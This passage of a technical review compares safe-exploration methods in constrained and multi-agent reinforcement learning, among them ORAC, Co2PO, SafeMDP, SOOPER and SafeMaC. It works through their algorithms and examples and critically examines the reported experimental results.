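McCarthy and colleagues tested ORAC in a maze with two paths to the goal. The short path leads through a square that costs 2 if it is unguarded and 20 if a guard is there. The long path always costs 4. The budget of 5 applies to the worst 5% of runs. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, which would satisfy a budget on average cost, but its worst runs cost 20, so the long path is the correct choice.

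Each method had ten training runs of 500,000 steps. When the guard appeared in 15% of episodes, ORAC found the long path in all ten runs and WCSAC in six. When the guard appeared in 10%, ORAC succeeded in eight runs and WCSAC in three. A method that limited only the average cost always took the short path, as expected.

The result supports the claim that optimism can make a cautious learner explore more, though ORAC also benefited from a small bonus that McCarthy and colleagues placed in one corner of the maze. They added it to encourage agents to take the long path, because agents in early experiments had got stuck there.

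They also report that ORAC needed fewer steps on average (230,000 in the 15% case, compared with 308,000 for WCSAC). But they counted every failed run as 500,000 steps. Without the failures, WCSAC's average is 180,000, so its successful runs were faster than ORAC's. In the 10% case, the successful runs took about 250,000 steps with WCSAC and 204,000 with ORAC.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. In two navigation tasks at two levels of risk aversion, ORAC earned slightly more reward than WCSAC in three of the four comparisons, but the differences were well within the spread between runs. In a simulation of a building's energy use, ORAC's reward was −1,299 and WCSAC's was −1,418. Their costs in the worst 5% of runs were 703 and 700, both below the limit of 720. In one navigation task with a cost limit of 10, raising the optimism parameter β_R from 4 to 5 increased ORAC's cost in the worst half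 of runs from 9.6 to 13.5.

### The price of optimism

McCarthy and colleagues acknowledge that ORAC doesn't guarantee safe exploration, and the costs they report come from separate evaluations of the target policy. Li and colleagues counted the accidents during training itself. They trained simulated cars for 512,000 steps with three relevant methods: an ordinary method with a multiplier, ORAC's exploration combined with their own cost estimates, and their own method, COX-Q. Unsafe events here are collisions and departures from the road:

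| Scenario | Method | Unsafe events in training | Unsafe events in 2,000 test runs | Test runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | Ordinary multiplier | 1,570 | 196 | 2 |
| Overtaking | ORAC exploration | 3,215 | 100 | 887 |
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 1,665 | 103 | 0 |
| Intersection | Ordinary multiplier | 1,755 | 35 | 0 |
| Intersection | ORAC exploration | 3,589 | 19 | 12 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 1,123 | 14 | 0 |
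| T-junction | Ordinary multiplier | 1,965 | 57 | 0 |
| T-junction | ORAC exploration | 3,837 | 33 | 86 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 1,794 | 21 | 5 |

ORAC's exploration caused about twice as many accidents in training as the ordinary method but led to safer final policies. At the intersection, ORAC had 1,834 more accidents in training and 0.008 fewer per run afterwards. If all accidents were equally bad, it would take about 230,000 runs to prevent as many accidents as the extra exploration caused. Nobody would accept those extra accidents on a public road, but in a simulator they harm no one, so the safer policy is a net benefit from the first real run.

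COX-Q suggests that most of the extra accidents were unnecessary. It also explores optimistically, but it searches for actions that improve reward without increasing cost, and it shortens any exploratory step that would exceed the budget. If the expected cost is 2 below the budget and rises by 4 per unit of exploration, the step can be at most half a unit long.

Li and colleagues trained each method only once on these tasks. ORAC's exploration didn't always prevent excessive caution, since 44% of the overtaking runs timed out.

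COX-Q's control depends on accurate cost estimates, which a learner lacks early in training. In navigation tasks where accidents were rare, the critics underestimated cost at first, and the learner exceeded its budget whichever exploration method it used. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) also attributes violations to underestimated cost, and raises the estimated cost of states that resemble dangerous ones stored in memory.

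McCarthy and colleagues attribute poor exploration to overestimated cost. The two diagnoses are compatible, because a learner that underestimates a danger runs into it and corrects the estimate, while one that overestimates the danger avoids it and so doesn't discover the error. Raising all cost estimates would reduce accidents but could also leave more learners stuck with poor policies.

### Messages when danger is near

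Optimism alone still doesn't tell two robots which side to choose. Patel and Truong (2026), in *Co2PO*, argue that many safety failures in teams come from poor coordination, such as bad timing or not knowing what a partner intends. Their method adds communication to a constrained team algorithm. At every step, it works as follows:

1. Each agent estimates the probability p that its own cost will exceed 0.1 within the next few steps. (The listed setting is eight steps, but the main results match those of a version with three.)
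2. If p is above a threshold τ, the agent writes a message on a shared blackboard. The message contains a summary of its state, its learned intention, a signal for giving way, and p itself.
3. Each agent reads up to three messages from the others, choosing those whose state summaries are most similar to its own.
4. Each agent chooses its action from its own observation and these messages.

The threshold adjusts so that agents write in about 5% of steps. It rises when they write more often than that and falls when they write less often.

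Each agent learns by minimising

$$L_{\text{clip}}(A_R - \lambda A_C) + 0.001\,\mathbb{E}[w] + 0.5\,L_{\text{hazard}}.$$

The first term is the clipped update of MAPPO-Lagrangian, where A_R and A_C are the reward and cost advantages. The variable w is 1 when the agent writes and 0 otherwise, so the middle term discourages unnecessary messages. L_hazard penalises predictions of danger that don't match the costs that followed.

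In the corridor, a robot that predicts a collision could announce that it is keeping right, and its partner could respond in the same step. The designer can remove the lamp after training, but the blackboard has to remain available when the robots are in use.

### Results on the velocity tasks

Patel and Truong tested Co2PO on four velocity tasks, in which agents move a simulated robot as fast as they can without exceeding a speed limit. The cost budget was 25 per episode, and each method had three training runs of three million steps. HAPPO, like MAPPO, has no cost constraint, and it updates the agents one after another. The averages over the four tasks were:

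| Method | Peak cost | Early return | Best feasible return | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 855 | 1023 | 866 | 525.34 |
| HAPPO | 792 | 1124 | 1023 | 536.05 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 881 | 1593 | 1.54 |
| MACPO | 79 | 622 | 738 | 6.94 |
| Co2PO | 231 | 1221 | 1709 | 12.30 |

Early return covers the first million steps. Best feasible return is the highest return at any evaluation that met the budget. Compared with MAPPO-Lagrangian, Co2PO learned faster and found feasible policies with about 7% higher return, but its peak cost was more than a hundred times as high. Patel and Truong conclude that tolerating early violations helps a team reach a better safe policy.

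Violations alone don't improve learning. MACPO had a higher peak cost than MAPPO-Lagrangian but less than half of MAPPO-Lagrangian's feasible return. HAPPO's peak cost was more than three times Co2PO's, yet HAPPO had a lower return early in training.

The peak costs in this comparison are uncertain because they don't match the results for the individual tasks, which average about 137 for Co2PO, 8 for MACPO and 4 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. MACPO's peak was higher than MAPPO-Lagrangian's in only one of the four tasks, so its poor result is weak evidence about the value of violations. Co2PO's peak is far above MAPPO-Lagrangian's in both sets of figures.

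Co2PO's violations also continued beyond early training, contrary to what Patel and Truong say. Over the whole of training, 29–45% of its evaluation episodes exceeded the budget. It took between 1.6 and 2.8 million of the three million steps to become feasible, while MAPPO-Lagrangian was feasible at 16,000 steps. Feasibility here probably means lasting compliance, because no time is listed for MAPPO even though some of its evaluations met the budget.

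### Communication or tolerance?

Patel and Truong describe the early violations as an intentional relaxation of the constraint, but Co2PO's update has no term that relaxes it. The violations may instead come from the hyperparameter settings. Co2PO's multiplier starts at 0.1 and MAPPO-Lagrangian's at 0.78, so constraint costs initially count for much less in Co2PO. MAPPO-Lagrangian's multiplier also has a step size 50 times smaller, which may have kept its team too cautious. The team used only 6% of its cost budget. Co2PO's policy learning rate is also more than five times as high.

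Tests on two of the tasks help separate communication from these settings. Patel and Truong removed the blackboard and left the rest of Co2PO's training unchanged. The best feasible returns for the half-cheetah and the ant were:

| | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| **MAPPO-Lagrangian's settings** | 1904 and 1374 | not tested |
| **Co2PO's settings** | 1907 and 1365 | 2054 and 1468 |

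Without messages, Co2PO achieved no higher feasible return than MAPPO-Lagrangian, despite its more tolerant settings, faster learning and hazard prediction. With messages, the return rose by about 8%, so communication seems to account for the improvement in these two tasks.

Tolerating some violations during training may still be necessary for the messages to work. The hazard predictor learns from examples of danger, and a team that almost never exceeds the speed limit produces few of them. The experiments don't include a test of this, which would give agents messages but use MAPPO-Lagrangian's settings.

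Agents also have to be selective about when they write messages. When they wrote at every step, the returns were 1915 and 1284, no better overall than without messages. When Patel and Truong removed the training signal for hazard prediction, the ant's return fell to 566 and its final cost rose to 28.2, above the budget.

### One body or several

The agents in the velocity tasks are parts of a single robot, although Patel and Truong describe them as sharing a space and disturbing each other's movement. *Multi-agent Coordination via Flow Matching* (2025) explains that in the underlying benchmark, each agent controls some of the robot's joints, and all agents typically share the reward. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Velocity*, the cost is 1 for every step above the speed limit and 0 otherwise. A peak cost of 137 therefore means that a simulated robot ran too fast for about 137 steps,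 which does little harm and is easy to undo.

Such tasks require some coordination. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) examined five similar tasks in which agents share a body. In all five, an agent's past behaviour helped predict what its teammates would do next, and in three, the agents' simultaneous actions were also linked. Memory improved performance in only one, so current observations were usually enough. The results show that joints learn to move together, but because the tasks had no safety constraint, they don't show that a team of separate robots can get through a dangerous phase in which the robots keep choosing opposite sides.

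Co2PO's multi-goal tasks are closer to the corridor, because two separate simulated ants have to reach their own targets in a shared space. Patel and Truong report a feasible return of 13.00 for HAPPO, 10.00 for Co2PO and 7.09 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. But they also say that no method met the budget in any multi-goal task, in which case there would be no feasible return to report.

The results for the individual tasks explain the contradiction. All the feasible returns come from the easiest level, where every method had a cost of zero. Safety-Gymnasium's *MultiGoal* states that this level has no costs, so HAPPO's lead there has nothing to do with safety.

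The two harder levels do have costs, and on them every method exceeded the budget in every evaluation episode. At the middle level, after three million training steps in which violations were tolerated, Co2PO finished with a return of 2.59 and a cost of 79. HAPPO, which ignores costs, finished with a higher return of 8.84 and a lower cost of 47.

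## Expanding the set of actions known to be safe

A learner can start from behaviour already known to be safe and expand from there. It takes only actions it can certify as safe, and among those it prefers the ones that will let it certify more. Methods that tolerate violations, by contrast, learn which actions are unsafe by taking them.

This works only if evidence about one action is also evidence about others. If safety changes gradually from place to place, a measurement in one place is evidence about nearby places.

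### SafeMDP step by step

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) turned this idea into an algorithm, SafeMDP, for a single agent on a finite map. The agent knows where each move leads but not the safety value r(s) of each state, which it can measure only by visiting that state, and only with some error. A state is safe if r(s) is at least a threshold h.

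The designer has to supply a set of starting states, S₀, that are known to be safe and that the agent can move between. A single state where the agent can stay put is enough. The designer also has to supply a Lipschitz constant L, the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. If L is 0.1 per metre, the safety values of two places three metres apart differ by at most 0.3.

The measurements go into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every state an estimate μ and an uncertainty σ, including states the agent has never visited. From these the algorithm forms the interval

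$$\mu(s) \pm \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(s),$$

with β large enough that all the intervals contain the true values at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The lower end is l(s) and the upper end is u(s). New data can tighten an interval but never widen it, so a state that is certified once stays certified.

SafeMDP then repeats these steps:

1. Measure the safety value at the current state and update the intervals.
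2. Certify every state s for which some state s′ in the current safe set satisfies l(s′) − L·d(s, s′) ≥ h, where d is the distance between the two. The left-hand side is the lowest value s could have if s′ is as bad as its interval allows and safety falls as steeply as L allows.
3. Add a certified state to the safe set only if the agent can reach it in one move from the old safe set and can get back there through certified states.
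4. Find the expanders. These are states in the safe set where a measurement as high as u would certify at least one more state.
5. Travel to the expander with the widest interval by the shortest safe path. Stop when no expander has an interval wider than a chosen tolerance ε.

The return check in step 3 serves the same purpose as Moldovan and Abbeel's return rule, but it takes less computation because SafeMDP handles it separately from the safety values.

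Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state. They also prove that, after finitely many measurements, the safe set contains every state that any algorithm could certify to within ε by safe steps from S₀. The bound on the number of measurements grows with the size of that region, and halving ε at least quadruples the bound. The proof assumes that moves are deterministic. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) adapts the reach and return checks to environments where the same move can have different results.

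### One expansion with numbers

Suppose a robot stands on square 0, the first in a row of floor squares spaced one metre apart. The safety value is the floor's grip, the threshold h is 0.3, and L is 0.1 per metre. The robot knows only that its own square is safe, so the lower bound on grip there is 0.3. The test for square 1 gives 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, which is below the threshold.

The robot measures the grip where it stands, and the interval becomes 0.45 to 0.65. For square 1, the test now gives 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35, so the robot is allowed to go there. For square 2, it gives 0.25, so the robot is still not allowed there.

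On square 1, the robot measures again and gets an interval of 0.52 to 0.72. The test gives 0.42 for square 2 and 0.32 for square 3, and certifies both. Only square 2 joins the safe set in this round, because square 3 is two moves away from the old set, but square 3 can join in the next round. If the robot could roll down a step from square 1 to square 2 but not climb it, square 2 would stay out as well, unless another certified route led back up.

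The result depends heavily on L. If the true grip on square 0 is 0.55 and the designer had set L at 0.3, even a perfect measurement there would guarantee a grip of only 0.55 − 0.3 = 0.25 on square 1, and the robot would never leave its starting square. If L is too low, the robot moves faster but can wrongly certify a square as safe, such as a patch of oil whose edge is steeper than L allows.

### A rover on Mars

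Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on height data from Mars, in an area of 120 by 70 metres with a hill the rover could not climb and a crater it could not leave. The rover could handle slopes of up to 30°, but they set the limit at 25° to be cautious. In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, without attempting an unsafe move.

The alternatives show what each part of the algorithm contributes. Without the return check, the rover soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Without the safety test, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move, as did a rover that explored at random. A version that went to the most uncertain safe place, whether or not visiting it could expand the safe set, stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

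These runs don't test the theorem. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, aiming for safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run. They certified moves directly from the Gaussian process and used L only to find expanders. They also had to tune the model to get both safety and useful exploration.

### A cheaper estimate of safety

Updating a Gaussian process takes time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) replaces the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of nearby measurements. Its algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores a few running totals for each state. A new measurement changes only the totals of states within a distance λ, so each update takes the same time regardless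 of the amount of data.

If all measurements within λ count equally and there are N of them, the estimate is off by at most

$$L\lambda + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\!\Big(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\Big)}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ for all states and times together. Here σ describes the measurement noise and |S| is the number of states. With the settings that Murali and colleagues used on a 20 × 20 grid (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05), the bound is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below Lλ = 0.08, because the average includes neighbours whose true values differ. The expansion test subtracts another 0.08 for the distance to the next square. A square's estimated safety therefore has to exceed the threshold by more than 0.16 before it can certify its neighbour.

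Murali and colleagues acknowledge that the safe set expands more cautiously and needs more measurements as a result. Their guarantee for the final policy is also loose at these settings. It allows the return to fall short of the best safe return by 2β̄/(1 − γ), where β̄ must exceed 0.08. With γ = 0.99, the allowed shortfall is more than 16, while the maximum possible return is 100 if each step earns at most 1.

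On a 40 × 40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP's exploration phase took 0.79 seconds, compared with 10.73 seconds for SNO-MDP, an earlier method that uses Gaussian processes. CoLSafe-MDP had no violations and SNO-MDP had one. Their final policies earned average rewards of 0.981 and 0.567, respectively.

Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSafe-MDP certified 1,979 safe states and SNO-MDP certified 674. The larger number can't be a count of distinct squares, since the grid has only 1,600 and a sixth of them are unsafe. The version of SNO-MDP in the comparison is also designed to stop expanding once its best policy leads back into the certified area. The results therefore show a gain in speed much more clearly than a gain in the size of the certified area.

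### Cautious about safety, hopeful about everything else

CoLSafe-MDP keeps two safe sets. The pessimistic set uses the lower bounds and contains the states that are almost certainly safe. The optimistic set uses the upper bounds and contains every state that might still be safe. The agent moves only within the pessimistic set but uses the optimistic set to choose its targets. When it later pursues reward, it assumes the highest reward consistent with the data.

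ORAC, by contrast, is also optimistic about cost, so its learner has accidents while it explores. Optimism about reward is much less dangerous. If a robot overestimates the reward at a shelf certified as safe, it drives there, finds nothing and lowers its estimate.

*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) applies the same combination to an agent that doesn't know how its actions will move it, such as a drone in turbulent air. The agent keeps every model of its movement that fits the data so far. It carries out only plans that obey the constraints and end in a known safe set under all of these models. Among those plans, it picks one that reaches a poorly understood state under at least one model.

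If the drone arrives where the optimistic model predicts, it collects data there, but even if it ends up somewhere else, the deviation shows that the model was wrong. The drone doesn't have to fly back after each trial or start again from a fixed position, as long as a safe way back exists at all times.

Exploration can also stop early. One version of the algorithm compares the reward its best certified plan is guaranteed to earn with the most any plausible plan could earn. If these are 9.5 and 10, further exploration can add at most 0.5, and the agent does not need to learn about the rest of its environment.

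### Falling back on a trusted policy

SafeMDP needs a map with finitely many states. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts instead from a trusted policy that is safe but conservative. A designer might train this policy in a simulator or on previously recorded data. The paper's algorithm, SOOPER, lets a learning policy act until it might exceed the cost budget, then switches to the trusted policy.

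Let c_{<t} be the discounted cost so far in the episode and d the budget. Before each action a, SOOPER computes

$$\Phi = c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q_c(s_t, a),$$

where Q_c is a pessimistic forecast of the cost of taking action a and following the trusted policy from then on. The forecast adds a penalty wherever the learned model of the environment is uncertain. If Φ is below d, the learner's action goes ahead. Otherwise the trusted policy takes over.

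Suppose the budget is 5 and the cost so far is 2, ignoring discounting. The learner proposes a shortcut with a forecast cost of 2.5. The total would be 4.5, which is within budget, so the car takes the shortcut, which costs 0.5. The next proposal has a forecast of 2.8, which would bring the total to 2.5 + 2.8 = 5.3, so the trusted policy takes over. The remaining budget of 2.5 is enough because the previous forecast already included about 2 for driving on from this point under the trusted policy.

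The learner trains in its own model of the environment, where it can try any action. A simulated run ends as soon as the fallback rule would apply, and the learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the trusted policy would still have earned. If that estimate is 3 and another safe route would earn 6, the learner has an incentive to find the other route. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will make later predictions less pessimistic.

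Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove an upper limit on the total reward lost during learning, whereas earlier methods could perform arbitrarily badly until exploration was over. The proofs assume that the uncertainty estimates are reliable, that the trusted policy is safe under every plausible model, and that from any state this policy costs no more than the best safe policy would.

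In five simulated tasks, SOOPER started with policies trained under slightly wrong dynamics. It met the constraints throughout learning in all five, and no other method that met them clearly outperformed it. It also met the constraints while balancing a pole from camera images and while improving a policy trained on two million recorded steps.

The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Across five repetitions, the car met the safety constraint throughout training and ended up earning about twice as much reward as the trusted policy. The practical version of SOOPER estimates uncertainty from how much several neural networks disagree, so the proofs apply only to the extent that those estimates are reliable. SOOPER also needs episodes with resets, and its guarantee covers only expected cost.

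### Regions that safe trials cannot reach

SafeMDP's guarantee covers only what the agent can reach by safe steps from S₀. Prajapat and colleagues describe the same limit for whole policies. The set of safe policies generally consists of separate regions, and an agent that carries out only safe policies can't discover a region cut off from the one where it starts. Their guarantee therefore covers only policies the agent can reach from already certified ones along a continuous path of safe policies.

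The two ways of passing in the corridor are an example. Let a and b be how far each robot steers to its own right, from −1 at the left wall to 1 at the right. The robots face each other, so the sideways gap between them is |a + b|, and they need a gap of at least 1. If both keep left, a = b = −1 and the gap is 2, the same as if both keep right. But any gradual change from one to the other takes a + b from −2 to 2, passing through 0, where the robots meet head-on. A team that starts with keeping left as its only certified plan earns 4 and never reaches keeping right, which earns 10.

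That is true if the robots can vary only their steering. If they can also vary their speed, they can slow down over successive runs until they no longer enter the corridor, change sides while standing still, and then speed up again on the right. Every policy in this sequence is safe. A designer can therefore sometimes connect two safe regions by giving the learner something else to vary.

A cost budget can also allow a crossing that a hard limit would forbid. Suppose a bump costs 1, the trusted policy costs 0.2 per run and the budget is 1.5. SOOPER's rule then allows an untested pass that might end in one bump, because the forecast cost is at most 1.2. With the budget of 0.02 from the earlier corridor example, the rule would block that pass.

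Outside information can also expand the set of actions known to be safe. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tune the antennas of a simulated mobile network, where a bad setting can leave users without coverage. Before tuning a new antenna, their algorithm finds the existing antenna that behaves most like it and copies ten data points from that antenna. In their example, this created three separate safe regions at the start, so the search could jump between them.

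Relying on another antenna weakens the safety guarantee, because a setting that is safe for one antenna may be unsafe for another. The algorithm also measures the antennas' similarity using a different setting from the one it is about to tune. Castell Blasco and Bouton warn that a poorly matched antenna reduces the benefit. A poor match could presumably also lead the algorithm to classify an unsafe setting as safe.

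### Manoeuvres that are safe only together

Two robots hold the ends of a sheet of glass, which breaks if one end is more than 10 cm higher than the other. The safety value is 10 minus the height difference in centimetres, and the threshold is 0. The robots' arms move in steps of 20 cm. If both arms go up one step, the sheet stays level, but if only one does, the sheet breaks.

The expansion test can't certify the joint lift. If the distance between two positions is the sum of both robots' movements, L is 1 per centimetre. From the starting position, which has a safety value of 10, the test gives 10 − 20 = −10 for a lift by one robot and 10 − 40 = −30 for a lift by both, although the true value after the joint lift is 10. A smaller L wouldn't help, because any L small enough for the test to certify the joint lift would also let it certify the solo lift, which is closer to the starting position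 and would break the glass.

The problem disappears if the arms can move by any amount. When robot A goes up 4 cm, the test gives 10 − 4 = 6. When robot B then goes up 4 cm, the test gives 6 − 4 = 2, and the sheet is level again. The robots can climb to any height this way. A designer who knows that only the difference in height matters could also define distance by that difference, and the test would then certify the joint lift at once. But the designer has to supply this knowledge, because no safe trial with the notched arms could reveal it.

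A team can safely work up to a joint manoeuvre if it can break the manoeuvre into steps that are each safe even when a partner hasn't moved yet. The robots waiting at the ends of their corridor can do this, since either can safely drive forward alone. An algorithm that expands the safe set chooses moves for the information they provide, so it can choose this one despite the lost reward. It could send one robot along its right-hand wall, measure the clearance, and then let the other move slowly forward along the opposite wall.

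This requires one controller that chooses actions for both robots and treats each pair of positions as a state. Each added robot multiplies the number of states, and the limit Murali and colleagues prove on the length of exploration grows at least in proportion to that number. Robots that choose separately could also lose some of the joint actions certified as safe, as they do with separate masks.

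### SafeMaC: several agents on one map

Prajapat, Turchetta and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Multi-Agent Learning for Safe Coverage Control*, extended certified exploration to a team. Their algorithm, SafeMaC, places several agents so that together they observe as much as possible, for example drones that monitor gorilla nests and have to avoid bad weather. Agent i observes a disc D_i around its location. With ρ(v) for the density of nests at location v and |V| for the number of locations, the objective is

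$$F = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_i \;\sum_{v \,\in\, D_i \setminus (D_1 \cup \dots \cup D_{i-1})} \rho(v).$$

The inner sum skips locations that an earlier agent already observes, so each nest counts once. If two drones each see ten nests, including four that both see, the team has covered 16.

Finding the best placement is NP-hard even if the density is known. However, placing drones one at a time, each where it adds the most coverage, always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This guarantee depends on the fact that an extra drone never adds more coverage to a larger team than it would to a smaller one.

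The drones know neither the density nor which locations are safe. SafeMaC places the discs using optimistic estimates of both. Each drone then targets the spot in its own disc where the density is least certain. If that spot is certified as safe, the drone flies there and measures the density. If not, it first measures safety at certified locations nearby until it can either certify the spot or rule it out. The process ends when the density under the discs is known well enough and no location there is still of uncertain safety.

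SafeMaC guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every location the agents visit is safe and that after a finite number of measurements

$$F_{\text{found}} \ge \Big(1 - \frac{1}{e}\Big) F_{\text{best}} - \epsilon,$$

where the best coverage counts only what the agents can safely reach. If unsafe terrain separates some of the agents, SafeMaC treats each connected group as a team of its own, because a drone in one safe region can't help in another.

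The experiments tested SafeMaC with three simulated agents on a 30 × 30 grid, in three settings: random maps, maps with obstacles, and gorilla nests in a sanctuary, where cloud cover represented dangerous weather. Each result is an average over 50 instances. One alternative explored everything it could safely reach before placing the agents. SafeMaC achieved similar coverage and was up to 50% more sample-efficient, because it didn't explore places irrelevant to the final placement. Another maximised coverage within the certified area and gathered safety information only as a by-product. It finished quickly but got stuck at much lower coverage. Further tests used up to 15 agents on larger grids.

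### When agents endanger one another

SafeMaC's safety value q(v) depends on a single location and does not change if a second drone is already there, so two drones could collide at a certified location without breaking the guarantee. The objective discourages overlapping discs, but only through the reward. The obstacles in the experiments are fixed, and SafeMaC leaves detailed flight-path planning to other software.

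This makes the problem much easier. If a location is safe for one drone, it is safe for all of them, so each measurement helps the whole team. If safety depended on where two drones are at the same time, the grid's 900 locations would become 810,000 pairs, and a measurement would apply mainly to similar pairs.

Cooperation in SafeMaC is also easy, because the drones divide up the work and each adds something whatever the others do. Later drones add less than earlier ones, so choosing for one drone at a time is good enough. This pattern doesn't hold in the waiting corridor, where only the second robot to move raises the reward. SafeMaC shows that a team can explore an unknown map safely and efficiently, but it doesn't address the case where agents have to take a risky step together.

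*Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) comes closer to that case. Each agent tunes its own control parameters a_i, but the reward f(a₁, …, a_N) depends on every agent's parameters, and a trial is safe only if this shared reward is at least h. There is no central coordinator, and each agent has access only to its own parameters and those of its direct neighbours, as in a line of vehicles where each communicates with the one ahead and the one behind.

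Such an agent can get different rewards for the same choice on different trials because a more distant agent has changed its parameters. Tokmak and colleagues treat this as a reward function that drifts over time. Each agent fits a Gaussian process over its neighbourhood and time, predicts one trial ahead, and chooses among parameters whose predicted lower bound is at least h. They model the drift as slow at the beginning, when all the agents are cautious, and at the end, when they have nearly settled, with more abrupt changes allowed in between.

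The algorithm was tested in numerical examples and in a simulated line of vehicles. Its safety depends on the unseen agents changing about as smoothly as the model assumes. If two distant vehicles switched to a new joint strategy at the same moment, the others would observe only a jump in the reward, which could fall outside their confidence intervals.
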